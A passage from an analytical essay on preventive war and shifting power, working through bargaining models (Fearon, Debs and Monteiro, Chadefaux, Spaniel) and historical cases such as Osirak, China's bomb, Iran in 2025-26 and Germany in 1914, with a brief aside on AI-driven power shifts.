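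The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, 38 years after the first letter, and the United States had neither become a dictatorship nor started a nuclear war. This does not prove that waiting was safe, since a nuclear war in any of those years would have made Eisenhower's patience look like a terrible mistake. But a preventive war would have risked the same catastrophe at once, and future generations would have suffered from that too. The expense he feared might go on indefinitely did eventually end, though nobody could have counted on that in 1953.

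### Could anyone know that a loss is permanent?

Bismarck was less worried about the cost of staying armed. In *We Germans Fear God and Nothing Else in the World*, an extract from an 1888 speech, he told the German parliament that Germany had to be ready for coalitions "which no one can foresee". In *Speech to Reichstag on Diplomacy*, another extract from the same speech, he said that Germany should be as strong as possible and that the only problem was "the not very weighty one of money". If waiting under arms is cheap and nobody can predict who will be allied with whom, there is little reason to start a war to prevent a future that may never come.

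Bismarck did not consistently oppose preventive war, although Levy quotes him likening it to suicide for fear of death. In a Reichstag speech of November 1871, quoted in *The War Scare of 1875*, he openly endorsed the practice. The book allows that he may have meant the speech as a tactical warning to other powers, since he made it so publicly. His reasons are hard to identify because Germany's position looked so strong at the time, but the book suggests that he already feared hostile coalitions. It also stresses that the speech was far from official policy, because the emperor had the final say over foreign affairs.

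In that speech Bismarck praised Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who attacked in 1756 before the coalition against him was complete. But he also said that a government should choose the best moment for a war only "if a war really cannot be avoided". This condition is much stricter than Fearon's, which does not require the declining side to expect an attack at all. Frederick's attack is also an awkward example, because it was meant to prevent a permanent loss and almost caused one, the destruction of Prussia.

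Bismarck's condition requires a forecast, and believing that a loss is permanent requires an even bolder one, because it covers every later year. A small chance of recovery can make a large difference. Suppose again that A and B split the savings from peace evenly, that the discount factor is 0.95, and that A will not attack while it is ahead. If there is a 1-in-20 chance each year that the old balance will return for good, B waits, even though it has more than a one-in-three chance of still being weak after 20 years.

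A state that will be disarmed and occupied has better reason to think it will not recover than a state whose rival's economy is growing faster. The second state has to assume that the growth will continue, that its own allies will not help, and that the rival's government will not change. Anyone who expects AI to make a lead permanent would need to explain what would stop the losers from catching up.

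A government can have a reason to strike without being certain that a threat is real. Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, an essay published by the History News Network objected that preventive war depends on foretelling the future with certainty, which it considered an illusion. This is a fair criticism of officials who claimed to know what Iraq would do, but not of every argument for striking first. In the illustrative example with no useful later strike, the break-even point is 25 percent, so a 30 percent chance that the threat is real is enough. Nobody can check, however, whether the true figure is 30 percent or 20 percent, and that difference reverses the decision.

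Estimates of whether a strike will work deserve the same suspicion. An article in Military Strategy Magazine describes a "reflexive confidence" in the preventive option in American policy, and notes that Hillary Clinton's pledge to use force if Iran pursued a nuclear weapon prompted almost no debate about whether an attack would solve the problem. In the illustrative example, striking now is worse than waiting if the probability of success is below two-thirds, even when the government will never have another opportunity to strike.

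## When the rival chooses to arm, and may be hiding it

In the examples so far, A grows stronger without choosing to. Economic growth is roughly like that, but usually slow. A nuclear weapon could change each side's odds of winning a war much faster, and a government has to choose to build one. B can therefore try to influence that choice, most obviously by threatening to attack if A builds one.

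In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) found that such a threat keeps the peace if B can see what A is doing, even when the shift in power is very large.

In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.95, B would rather fight today than accept A's rise. If A can rise only by building weapons, and B can see the work begin, B would attack before the weapons A had paid for were ready. A therefore does better not to build, and B never has to attack. If the weapons would change the odds only slightly, B might tolerate them rather than fight, and A would then build them. Neither case ends in war. Here, B's threat to attack prevents the large, fast shift that causes war in Fearon's and Powell's models.

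### Arming in secret

In Debs and Monteiro's full model, A first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme. If it does, B may or may not find out. B then either attacks or offers A a settlement. If B does not attack, any programme A has started succeeds, and A can demand more in the next period.

When B finds no sign of arming, it cannot tell whether A is innocent or has hidden the work well. If B always took the lack of evidence as proof of innocence, A would arm in secret. If B always attacked, A would have no reason to spend money on weapons, and B would be fighting to stop a program that did not exist. The only stable outcome is one in which A sometimes arms and B sometimes attacks without evidence.

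Suppose a successful arms programme would move 10 units from B to A. A would lose 2 units by arming, and B would lose 3 by going to war. B is willing to attack without evidence once it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A is arming, since 30 percent of 10 is 3. A is willing to arm only if it has at least a 20 percent chance of completing the programme without being attacked. The table applies Debs and Monteiro's formulas to these illustrative figures.

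| Chance that B detects a programme | Chance that A arms | Chance of war | Share of wars in which A was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 77% | 64% |
| 50% | 46% | 69% | 47% |
| 70% | 59% | 61% | 23% |
| Above 80% | 0 | 0 | – |

Better detection makes war less likely and mistaken war much less likely. When the chance of detection is just below 80 percent, the chance of war is still about 55 percent. Just above 80 percent, it falls to zero, because A no longer thinks a secret programme is worth the money. Until that point, A arms more often as detection improves, because finding nothing becomes better evidence of innocence and A can exploit B's greater trust. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on how easy a programme is to watch, and an AI project may be harder to watch than a reactor.

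When an attacker loses less from war, its wars are more likely to be against a rival that is not arming. If B detects half of all programmes and loses 1 from a war instead of 3, a 10 percent suspicion that A is arming is enough for it to attack. A then arms only 18 percent of the time, but in 77 percent of the wars it was not arming. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more often it will be used against states that are not arming.

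The percentages are best read as each side's uncertainty about the other, since governments do not decide on war at random. The model also leaves out false alarms, so B may miss a real programme but never sees evidence of one that does not exist.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq. Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme in the 1980s, and United Nations inspectors dismantled it after the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors left in 1998. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade. Inspectors returned that November, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later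 concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

A clean report might not have been enough to prevent an attack. Iraq had fooled outsiders before, so a few months without a discovery did not prove much. American leaders expected to win quickly, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made them less willing to accept a small chance of catastrophe. The Bush administration had announced in 2002 that it would act against such threats before they were fully formed. In the model, a side with these beliefs will attack on weak evidence.

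The model differs from the Iraq case in two ways. In the model, B may attack without seeing any sign that A is arming, but American officials pointed to aluminium tubes and supposed uranium purchases. These were false alarms, which the model omits. The model also assumes that B would leave A alone if it knew that A was not arming. If the Bush administration also had other reasons to remove Saddam Hussein, better inspections might not have saved him.

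Saddam Hussein could have done more to show that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. After his capture, he told his American interrogator that he had feared revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran. A state with two enemies may not want to prove to one that it lacks a weapon if the other would find out too.

### Bargaining over the weapons

A rising side that expects an attack can also avoid it by giving up some of the power that frightens its rival. In the running example, A did much better by limiting its future chance of winning to 0.78 than by fighting a war today. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asked why states don't always do this.

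Chadefaux's model has only two periods. In the standard version, the sides bargain over territory and the odds of winning a war shift by themselves. With a discount factor of 0.95, war follows if A's chance of winning next period is more than about 2.05 times its chance today, plus a small allowance for B's cost of war. The multiple is so high because B has only one later period to suffer from its decline. Chadefaux then lets the sides also divide the military resources that determine the odds. In this version, war never happens, however large or fast the shift would have been, because A hands over enough of its future strength that it can't later demand more than the deal gives it.

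Peace here depends on both sides being able to trade power as freely as territory and knowing exactly what they are trading. Chadefaux gives real cases that come fairly close to this. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis by bargaining over the missiles, and India and Pakistan pulled troops back from their border in 2002. He also cites the French prime minister's order on 30 July 1914 to withdraw troops ten kilometres from the German frontier, though Germany declared war on France four days later.

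Chadefaux found several ways for such bargains to fail even when nobody is hiding anything. One side may care more about the future than the other, a third state may upset the balance, or domestic politics may prevent a deal. Some sources of power are also valuable in themselves. A reactor may provide electricity as well as material for a bomb, so a state that gives it up loses more than a military advantage.

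A state, B, can also pay its rival, A, not to build a bomb. The political scientist William Spaniel examined this arrangement in *Bargaining over the Bomb*. Suppose B sets the terms and has ruled out war. A gets 0.40 of the prize's yield each year without the bomb and would get 0.64 with it. Building one takes a year and costs A twice the prize's annual yield, which is equivalent to 0.10 a year with a discount factor of 0.95. B can therefore offer A 0.54 a year for as long as A does not build. If A took the money for a year and built the bomb anyway, it would end up with the equivalent of 0.535 a year, so it has no reason to cheat. B keeps 0.46 a year, compared with the equivalent of about 0.37 if A builds.

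This arrangement works because building the bomb is expensive, and the two sides can share what they save by not building it. If the bomb were free, B would have to pay A the full 0.64. B keeps paying only because A could still build, so A would be unwise to destroy its laboratories in return for a promise of future payments.

A watching state must also choose when to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models one state working on a bomb while another gets imperfect reports of its progress. Unless they make a deal, the watching state waits until success seems imminent, since the programme may stall without a war. This is again the option value of waiting, and peace lasts as long as the watcher believes it still has time. The watcher may misjudge this and be surprised by the bomb, or attack a programme that was nowhere near finished.

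In another paper, Bas and Coe found that the two sides are most likely to reach a deal either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. Only the prospect of a costly conflict makes either kind of deal possible. A late deal has to be more generous, and a state that breaks it faces an immediate attack instead of sanctions. So a state that expects a generous offer later will refuse a modest one now and keep working on the programme.

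### The Soviet Union, 1945–1954

American officials knew from 1945 that their monopoly on the atomic bomb would not last. The historian Gentile found that the idea of striking first if an enemy seemed about to threaten an atomic attack spread widely and influenced postwar planning. Leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of attacking first. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, weeks after the CIA had named mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

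The historian Marc Trachtenberg called the American lead a "wasting asset", an advantage that would disappear as Soviet forces grew. *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) discusses his argument that the impulse toward preventive war in the Cold War was much stronger than many scholars had realised. Trachtenberg had once thought such motives uncommon, but his research changed his mind. Some officials expressed them openly, including the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, who suggested in August 1950 that the United States might start a war to compel peace. The government quickly disowned the remark.

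The government chose to rearm instead. Between February and April 1950, the State Department official Paul Nitze led the team that wrote a new national security strategy, NSC-68, according to his biography, *America's Cold Warrior*. Although Nitze thought war considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn, the strategy rejected preventive war and called for a large military build-up. Eisenhower also rejected preventive war, despite his 1953 letter to Dulles. The Soviet Union went on to build a nuclear arsenal as large as the American one, and the two countries never fought a direct war.

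Moral dislike of striking first was probably part of the reason, but the United States also had less to gain from an attack than one might expect given its atomic monopoly. According to the historian Holloway, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. In the model's terms, the United States faced a large loss of relative power later, but war at the time was still unattractive.

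It is harder to establish how much the preventive motive influenced decisions. Jervis questions how Trachtenberg assembles scattered actions into a coherent policy, since leaders often improvise and contradict themselves. Betts praises the evidence but thinks Trachtenberg is a little too sympathetic to preventive war and says too little about its drawbacks. Two other historians in the roundtable question whether enough documents are open to researchers. The record is convincing evidence that serious people considered such a war, but not that they came close to starting one.

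### China, 1963–1964

An attack on China's nuclear programme looked much easier. The head of the American arms control agency remembered President John F. Kennedy wondering aloud whether an anonymous plane could destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how his administration responded to the programme.

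Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed these discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson show that officials went further, starting contingency plans for air attacks, discussing a commando raid with the Nationalist Chinese government in Taiwan, and repeatedly seeking Soviet help. The National Security Archive's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) reproduces a June 1963 diary entry in which the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission describes a White House discussion of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese plants. The government deleted this passage from its official documentary history.

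The planners knew little about their target. In July 1963 an American intelligence estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), stated that the gaps in the evidence were too large to judge the state of the programme. Analysts expected China to use plutonium in its first bomb, as every other nuclear power had done, but China used enriched uranium. A raid aimed mainly at stopping plutonium production might have missed the material that went into the bomb.

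They had not thought carefully about what a Chinese bomb would change, either. The Joint Chiefs had warned in 1961 of a marked effect on American security in Asia but did not describe it. Late in 1963 a State Department official, Robert Johnson, examined the question and concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in East Asia. He also warned that attacking without the Soviets would do serious political harm to the United States.

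The argument continued into 1964 under President Lyndon Johnson. Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, and the military studied options that included using nuclear weapons. But the Soviets were still not interested, and Johnson did not want a confrontation during an election campaign. China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. American officials then tried to slow further progress with trade controls, and in 1972 President Richard Nixon visited Beijing.

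Restraint turned out well, but some of the reasons for it had little to do with the merits of striking. The decision might have been different if Moscow had agreed to help, or if the test had not fallen just before an election. The case also suggests that leaders may overestimate how much power they stand to lose. Kennedy feared a historic disaster, but the analyst who studied the likely effects most closely concluded that they would be manageable.

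### Israel's attack on Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq and the IAEA was monitoring. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs" and that Israel would have been lost. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Militarily, the raid was completely successful, and Israel lost little in carrying it out.

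The Osirak raid's effect on Iraq's programme is much more disputed. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, argues that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. She adds in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq wanted Osirak for know-how it could use if it later obtained a more suitable reactor without inspections, and had not meant to make plutonium for weapons there.

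Defenders of the raid point out that it destroyed the centrepiece of Iraq's programme and that France refused to replace it. American officials, including Dick Cheney, credited the raid with sparing the United States a nuclear-armed Iraq in 1991. A 2005 Carnegie Endowment analysis disagrees, arguing that Saddam's nuclear ambitions grew from a side project into an obsession and that in 1991 he was closer to a bomb than he might ever have been through Osirak.

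Braut-Hegghammer has good evidence of what Iraq did after the raid, but what it would have done otherwise is partly guesswork, because Saddam might have started a weapons programme anyway during his long war with Iran. The raid seems to have hastened Iraq's decision to build a bomb but made the bomb harder to build. Nobody knows when Iraq would have begun without the raid, so we can't tell which effect was larger.

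In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the raid removed a known danger but also reduced the chance of detecting Iraq's next attempt. Iraq scattered, fortified and hid its new plants, and according to the Carnegie analysis, Israel remained unaware of them through most of the 1980s. In the 1991 war, 43 days of bombing did not destroy the programme, partly because the attackers did not know where some of the plants were. Inspectors on the ground finally ended the programme.

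### Iran in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Iran had a much more advanced nuclear programme than Iraq had in 1981. It had accepted limits on enrichment in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. In Spaniel's model, a state keeps making such concessions because its rival could still build weapons. But the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

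Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had taken steps to turn it into weapons. Three months earlier, the American director of national intelligence had testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Both statements could be true, since a state can be very close to a bomb without having decided to build one. An outside government can measure a state's uranium more easily than it can find out whether the state has made that decision.

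President Donald Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main nuclear sites. An early American military intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. According to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026), the stated aim was to prevent Iran from building an atomic bomb. After three months of fighting, the IAEA had made no major change to its assessment of the programme. Inspectors could not get in to look, so the unchanged assessment does not show that the bombing did no damage.

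Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the situation in November. The June 2025 bombing campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, whose condition the IAEA does not know. Iran declared that plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025, so they can't account for the enriched uranium.

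In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that experts warned Iran may still have enough 60 percent enriched uranium for up to ten bombs, after further processing. Ynet's Hebrew edition added that American intelligence believed Iran could still reach the large store at Isfahan, and that experts said Iran could make a bomb in less than a year. That forecast is hard to check because it depends on whether Iran has a working enrichment plant, which inspectors can't establish. The safest conclusion is that the attacks greatly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium but did not remove the material it had already enriched.

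It is also unclear whether the attacks have made Iran more determined to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 policy brief suggested that a strike may persuade a country with a small programme to give up, because rebuilding would cost too much. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild more quickly and has more reason to want a deterrent. She put Iran in the second group and warned that an attack could lead it to acquire a bomb sooner. Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute, predicted that Iran would try to rebuild in hidden or deeply buried plants and that follow-up strikes might be necessary. The second war fits his prediction, though it does not show that Iran had rebuilt anything. As with Osirak, the outside world now sees less of the programme than it did before the first strike.

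### Which programmes states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states are more likely to attack when they think the other country might use the bomb or become aggressive in other ways. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

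A history of violent conflict between two states is one of the strongest predictors that one will target the other's nuclear program. Fuhrmann and Kreps' estimate of this effect is nearly three times its standard error. Fox and colleagues reproduced the estimate in 2020 from the same data, which confirms the calculation but not the theory behind it. Authoritarian governments are also more likely to become targets. Every non-nuclear state whose facilities Fuhrmann lists as attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies also considered building the bomb or built it.

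In his case histories, Fuhrmann gives more weight to the military and diplomatic consequences of attacking. He thinks the expected military consequences helped deter the United States from attacking China, and from attacking North Korea in 1994, when officials seriously considered a strike. In the 1980s, India approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant and then called it off, partly because its officials feared condemnation. The case histories and the statistical findings could both be right, because such consequences may decide a close case without showing up in a comparison of many countries, most of which nobody ever wanted to attack.

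In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) used their results to assess how likely an attack on Iran was. They counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007, and both followed earlier wars between the same countries. Iran and Israel had never fought directly, so they judged an attack less likely than news coverage implied, though they did not rule one out. By the time of the June 2025 attack, the two countries had exchanged missile and air strikes in April and October 2024. The attack therefore fits the pattern, but those exchanges were part of the same confrontation and do not explain how it turned violent.

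Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that a strike on Iran would work. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their nuclear work in one place, while Iran had many sites, possibly including some unknown to outsiders, and the expertise to rebuild. The missing uranium and the uninspected plant at Isfahan suggest that they were right to worry about material and sites that bombers cannot find.

### How often states held back, and what strikes achieved

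Nine countries besides the United States have built nuclear weapons. Rivals discussed or planned attacks on at least six of them before or around the time those countries got the bomb: the Soviet Union, China, Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Nobody bombed any of these programmes before the first weapon was ready. Rivals usually chose restraint when the danger was greatest and they had seen it coming.

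The count makes restraint look somewhat more common than it was, because a country whose programme was bombed is less likely to end up on the list. Iraq and Syria both had programmes bombed, and neither got the bomb. Some states that held back also came close to attacking. William Perry, the American defence secretary during the crisis with North Korea, later said that the government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. A deal ended that crisis, but North Korea tested a bomb twelve years later.

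Strikes have delayed nuclear programs by widely varying amounts. An Allied air raid on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and Germany never built a bomb, for reasons that went well beyond the raids. The strike on Osirak closed off one route to a bomb for Iraq, but within ten years Iraq had nearly succeeded by another. Syria is the clearest success. It bulldozed the remains of its reactor after Israel's attack and is not known to have built another, though it had depended on North Korean help and was in a civil war from 2011. In Iran, about seventeen months after the first strikes, most of the enrichment plants were in ruins and nobody outside the country could account for the uranium.

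## How often the motive leads to war

Governments that feared a rival would get nuclear weapons usually did not attack. But there are few such cases, their political circumstances differed, and researchers cannot rerun one with a more patient government or a smaller shift in power. In a laboratory experiment, they can change either factor on its own and see whether people fight more.

### A bargaining game with 72 students

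Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) turned Fearon's model into a game that 72 students played for money. In each period, two anonymous players divided a $1 prize. A offered B a share, and B accepted or rejected it. If B rejected it, each player lost 20 cents and a computer drew a winner, who collected the whole prize in that period and every later one. A's chance of winning the draw was 30 percent in the first period and 70 percent after that.

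After each period, the computer continued the game with probability 0.7 for half of the students and 0.3 for the other half. This probability serves as a discount factor, because a period that may never come counts for less.

With a 0.7 chance of continuing, B could expect $2.13 from fighting in the first period but at most $1.56 from accepting, even if A offered the whole dollar, so B should have rejected every first offer. With a 0.3 chance, B could expect only 80 cents from fighting and should have accepted any first offer of about 73 cents or more.

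Each student played 11 opponents in turn, and then the whole series began again. The table shows how often B rejected the first offer.

| First offers | Chance of continuing: 0.3 | Chance of continuing: 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first series | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second series | 51% | 63% |
| 70 cents or more, first series | 24% | 43% |
| 70 cents or more, second series | 35% | 61% |

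A longer future led to more fighting, as Fearon's model implies, but in the first series the effect appeared only when offers were generous. In the second series, fighting was 12 percentage points more common with a longer future across all offers, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in twelve. For generous offers the gap was 26 points, which chance does not easily explain.

The students' behavior still differed greatly from the model's predictions. With a short future, the model predicted that A would make an acceptable offer and B would never fight, but B rejected half of the first offers. This was partly because A offered too little, an average of only 63 cents in the second series. But B also rejected about a third of the generous offers. With a long future, B accepted more than a third of the offers that the model predicted it would refuse.

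Tingley thinks the students were learning to play as the model predicts. Students with a long future did fight more in the second series, which fits the model, but students with a short future also rejected more of the generous offers, the opposite of what it predicts for them. Tingley also ran the long-future game with a class on game theory. Students who played after a lecture on repeated games were 9 percent more likely to reject offers than those who played before it. The margin of error runs from 5 percent less likely to 25 percent more likely, so this is weak support for the idea that people who understand the situation better will fight more.

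Lengthening the game also reduced the share of the total available that the two players lost by fighting. With a 0.7 chance of continuing, the game lasts 3.3 periods on average and they lose 12 percent by fighting. With a 0.3 chance, it lasts 1.4 periods and they lose 28 percent. Fearon's condition includes both effects, so the comparison is a fair test of the condition, but it can't show how much of the extra fighting came from fear of decline.

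Every student also faced the same shift in power, so there is no way to tell how often they would have fought if the odds had stayed the same. That comparison would be useful because so many of them fought when they had little reason to. The shift was also large, at 40 percentage points, when Powell thought even 25 was hard to find in the real world. Even so, it was worth fighting over only because it might leave B worse off for many periods. If the game had always ended after two periods, B would have done better to accept a generous first offer.

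### Statistics on states

In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) used a measurable definition of the motive and historical data to count how often it was present when states went to war and estimate how much it changed the probability of war. The motive was often present, but it had no consistent effect on that probability.

These findings are compatible. If one side was declining in six out of ten pairs of states that fought and in six out of ten pairs that stayed at peace, decline would be present in most wars but would not explain any of them.

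The way these studies measure power may explain why they find no effect. Levy objects to their use of a single index of national power, because governments fear specific developments. In 1904 Japan was watching Russia finish a railway, enlarge its Far Eastern fleet and fortify Port Arthur. In 1955 Israel was alarmed by an arms sale from Czechoslovakia to Egypt. An index based on the size of armies, economies and populations barely reflects such changes, some of which happen very quickly.

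If an index often misclassifies which governments fear decline, a large effect can look small. Suppose that half of all pairs of rivals include a government that fears decline, and that these pairs have a 4 percent risk of war over some period, compared with 1 percent for the others. If the index puts 40 percent of each group in the wrong category, the measured risks will be 2.8 and 2.2 percent. Fear of decline will then appear to raise the risk by about a quarter when it actually quadruples it, and a researcher could easily mistake the measured difference for no effect.

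Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) replaces each state's observed power with a statistical forecast of its future power, to get closer to what leaders expected. It finds that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start a war against it, as Fearon's argument requires. The study's main weakness is that the forecasts are the researchers' own. In 1949, American intelligence analysts expected the first Soviet bomb four years later than it came, and no model of power built long afterwards would reproduce that mistake.

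The direction of the effect is also a poor guide to how often the motive leads to war. Suppose two rivals have a 1-in-1,000 chance of going to war in a given year. A feared shift in power that tripled this chance would be an important cause of war, but the rivals would still have a 997-in-1,000 chance of remaining at peace that year.

Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, concluded that preventive conflict is more likely when the declining side starts with a large lead. Fearon's condition gives little reason to expect this. With a discount factor of 0.95, if A's chance of winning rises by 30 points, the left side of the condition is 0.28 when A starts at 0.1 and 0.26 when A starts at 0.5. Schub gets his result by adding two factors that depend on the starting balance. A war against a weak rival brings smaller losses, and its outcome is more certain, which matters to a government that dislikes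 risk.

Levy, by contrast, expects the greatest danger when the rising side will overtake its rival. Both could be right, since a larger shift and a larger initial lead for the declining side can each increase the danger when the other is held constant. But Levy's argument suggests watching a challenger that is about to overtake its rival, while Schub's suggests watching a weak state that is about to gain strength.

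Schub focuses particularly on states that are starting to acquire nuclear capability, because the expected shift in power is fairly easy to identify there. But a weak state may want the bomb because a much stronger enemy already threatens it. The enemy's hostility could then explain both the nuclear programme and the attack, and the expected shift might contribute less to the attack than it seems to.

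### The cases that go missing

None of these researchers could observe what leaders expected. Diaries and minutes sometimes reveal it, but nobody has them for hundreds of pairs of states over two centuries. Using the later balance of power as a substitute adds another problem, because a successful preventive war stops the shift, so the data show a war but no rising rival. Bell and Johnson's forecasts avoid this problem, though they may have other faults.

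Peaceful deals can also prevent a shift, so that it never appears in the record. Chadefaux points out that states create demilitarised zones or abandon arms programmes so that their rivals will not attack. Debs and Monteiro add that a state may never start to arm if it expects its rival to notice. Both sides have most reason to prevent the largest and most frightening shifts, so the shifts that do go ahead may be relatively harmless.

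Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals foresee a large shift in power. Eighty of them make a deal that prevents it, and five of the other 20 go to war. An observer who knew the leaders' motives would find that 5 percent of the cases led to war, while one who saw only the cases without a deal would find 25 percent. The 5 percent figure is the better estimate of how often fear of decline leads to war, but the 25 percent figure is more useful to a government that has already tried to negotiate and failed.

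### Taylor's claim and Levy's doubts

Taylor held that all the great-power wars of 1848 to 1918 began as preventive wars. E.H. Carr's view was similar. In a passage that Fearon quotes, Carr wrote that states fight the most serious wars to make themselves stronger or, "more often, to prevent another country from becoming militarily stronger".

Taylor's claim is only about a handful of wars. Even if he was right about all of them, the same fear may have been common in the long years of peace between them, so his claim is compatible with Lemke's finding that the motive is often present and has no consistent effect.

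Levy disagrees with Taylor about causes, since Levy knows of no war that the preventive motive was enough to cause. A looser test is whether the war would have happened without the motive. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 may meet that test, since Czech weapons were about to make Egypt much stronger. But Levy thinks the war also needed other conditions, and he sees no reason to name it after the preventive motive alone.

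The number of preventive wars also depends on which fears qualify as preventive motives. Levy counts only wars fought to prevent an adverse shift in military power. Jonathan Renshon, whose definition Levy rejects as too broad, would include wars to prevent a loss of status or prestige. The historian Paul Schroeder would add some wars that states fought because they expected the international order to break down. These broader definitions make Taylor's claim easier to defend but less informative about shifting power.

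### Germany in 1914

Germany's decisions in July 1914 are a good test, because even scholars who disagree about the outbreak of the war accept that German leaders feared Russia's growth. Russia expected to finish reforming its army and modernising its railways by 1917. According to Levy, Germany's military leaders were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought alone, but they worried that by 1917 they might no longer be able to beat Russia and France together.

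A stronger Russia could have hurt Germany and its ally Austria-Hungary without attacking either, by supporting the Slavic peoples of the Balkans more aggressively. Austrian and German leaders feared that this would destabilize Austria-Hungary, which had a large Slavic population of its own.

As Fearon argued, Russia could not have made itself safe by promising restraint. The promise would have been hard to monitor, since nobody could say exactly how much influence in the Balkans was too much. More importantly, once Russia had its new army, Austria would have had to accept a somewhat bolder Russian policy, so Russia would have had good reason to pursue one even if it had no wish to conquer anybody. This is almost exactly the commitment problem, except that the odds shift over several years of armament instead of in a single jump.

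Russia's behavior fits the theory less well. In the model, the rising side gives away nearly everything in the first period, because it only has to survive until it is stronger. Levy asks why Russia confronted Germany in 1914 instead of buying time until its army was ready. He suggests that one side may have misjudged how the balance was changing, that the two may have been looking at different kinds of military strength, or that domestic politics may have interfered. None of these explanations fits the simple model, in which both sides agree about the odds and each government acts as one person.

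Germany may not have been the only country with a preventive motive in 1914. A commentary published by H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, reports that Marc Trachtenberg accepts the standard description of 1914 as a preventive war but finds many parallels in the thinking of Russian and French leaders. He concludes that the preventive motive does not make Germany primarily responsible for the war. Preventive motives on both sides are also a puzzle for the theory, because two opponents who agree about the odds can't both expect their chances of beating each other to get worse. If leaders on both sides thought their position would get worse, at least one side was probably wrong, or they were worried about different things.

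Fearon doubts that this logic alone caused the war, because early in the crisis Germany apparently hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia. Such a diplomatic victory would not have stopped the Russian army from growing. It might have weakened Russia's alliance with France, the part of the problem German generals feared most, but a war was a much more certain remedy. A government that would have settled for a diplomatic victory was not acting on the preventive motive alone.

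Other historians give the motive more weight. Levy cites Fritz Fischer for the view that Germany's leaders wanted a war to block Russia and insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that Russia would take the blame. The evidence does not clearly distinguish between the two accounts. According to the historian Luigi Albertini, on 27 July the German chancellor was trying to convince Britain that Germany was working for peace, so that Britain would stay neutral if war came. A government determined to fight would have done this, but so would one that was gambling on a diplomatic success and wanted Britain to stay out if the gamble failed.

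Either way, this sort of deception is a problem of hidden information, and the preventive argument does not depend on hidden information. Fearon adds that because both sides valued striking first so highly, relatively few signals of resolve were enough to commit them to war. The fear of Russia does not explain why nobody managed to back away from war during July.

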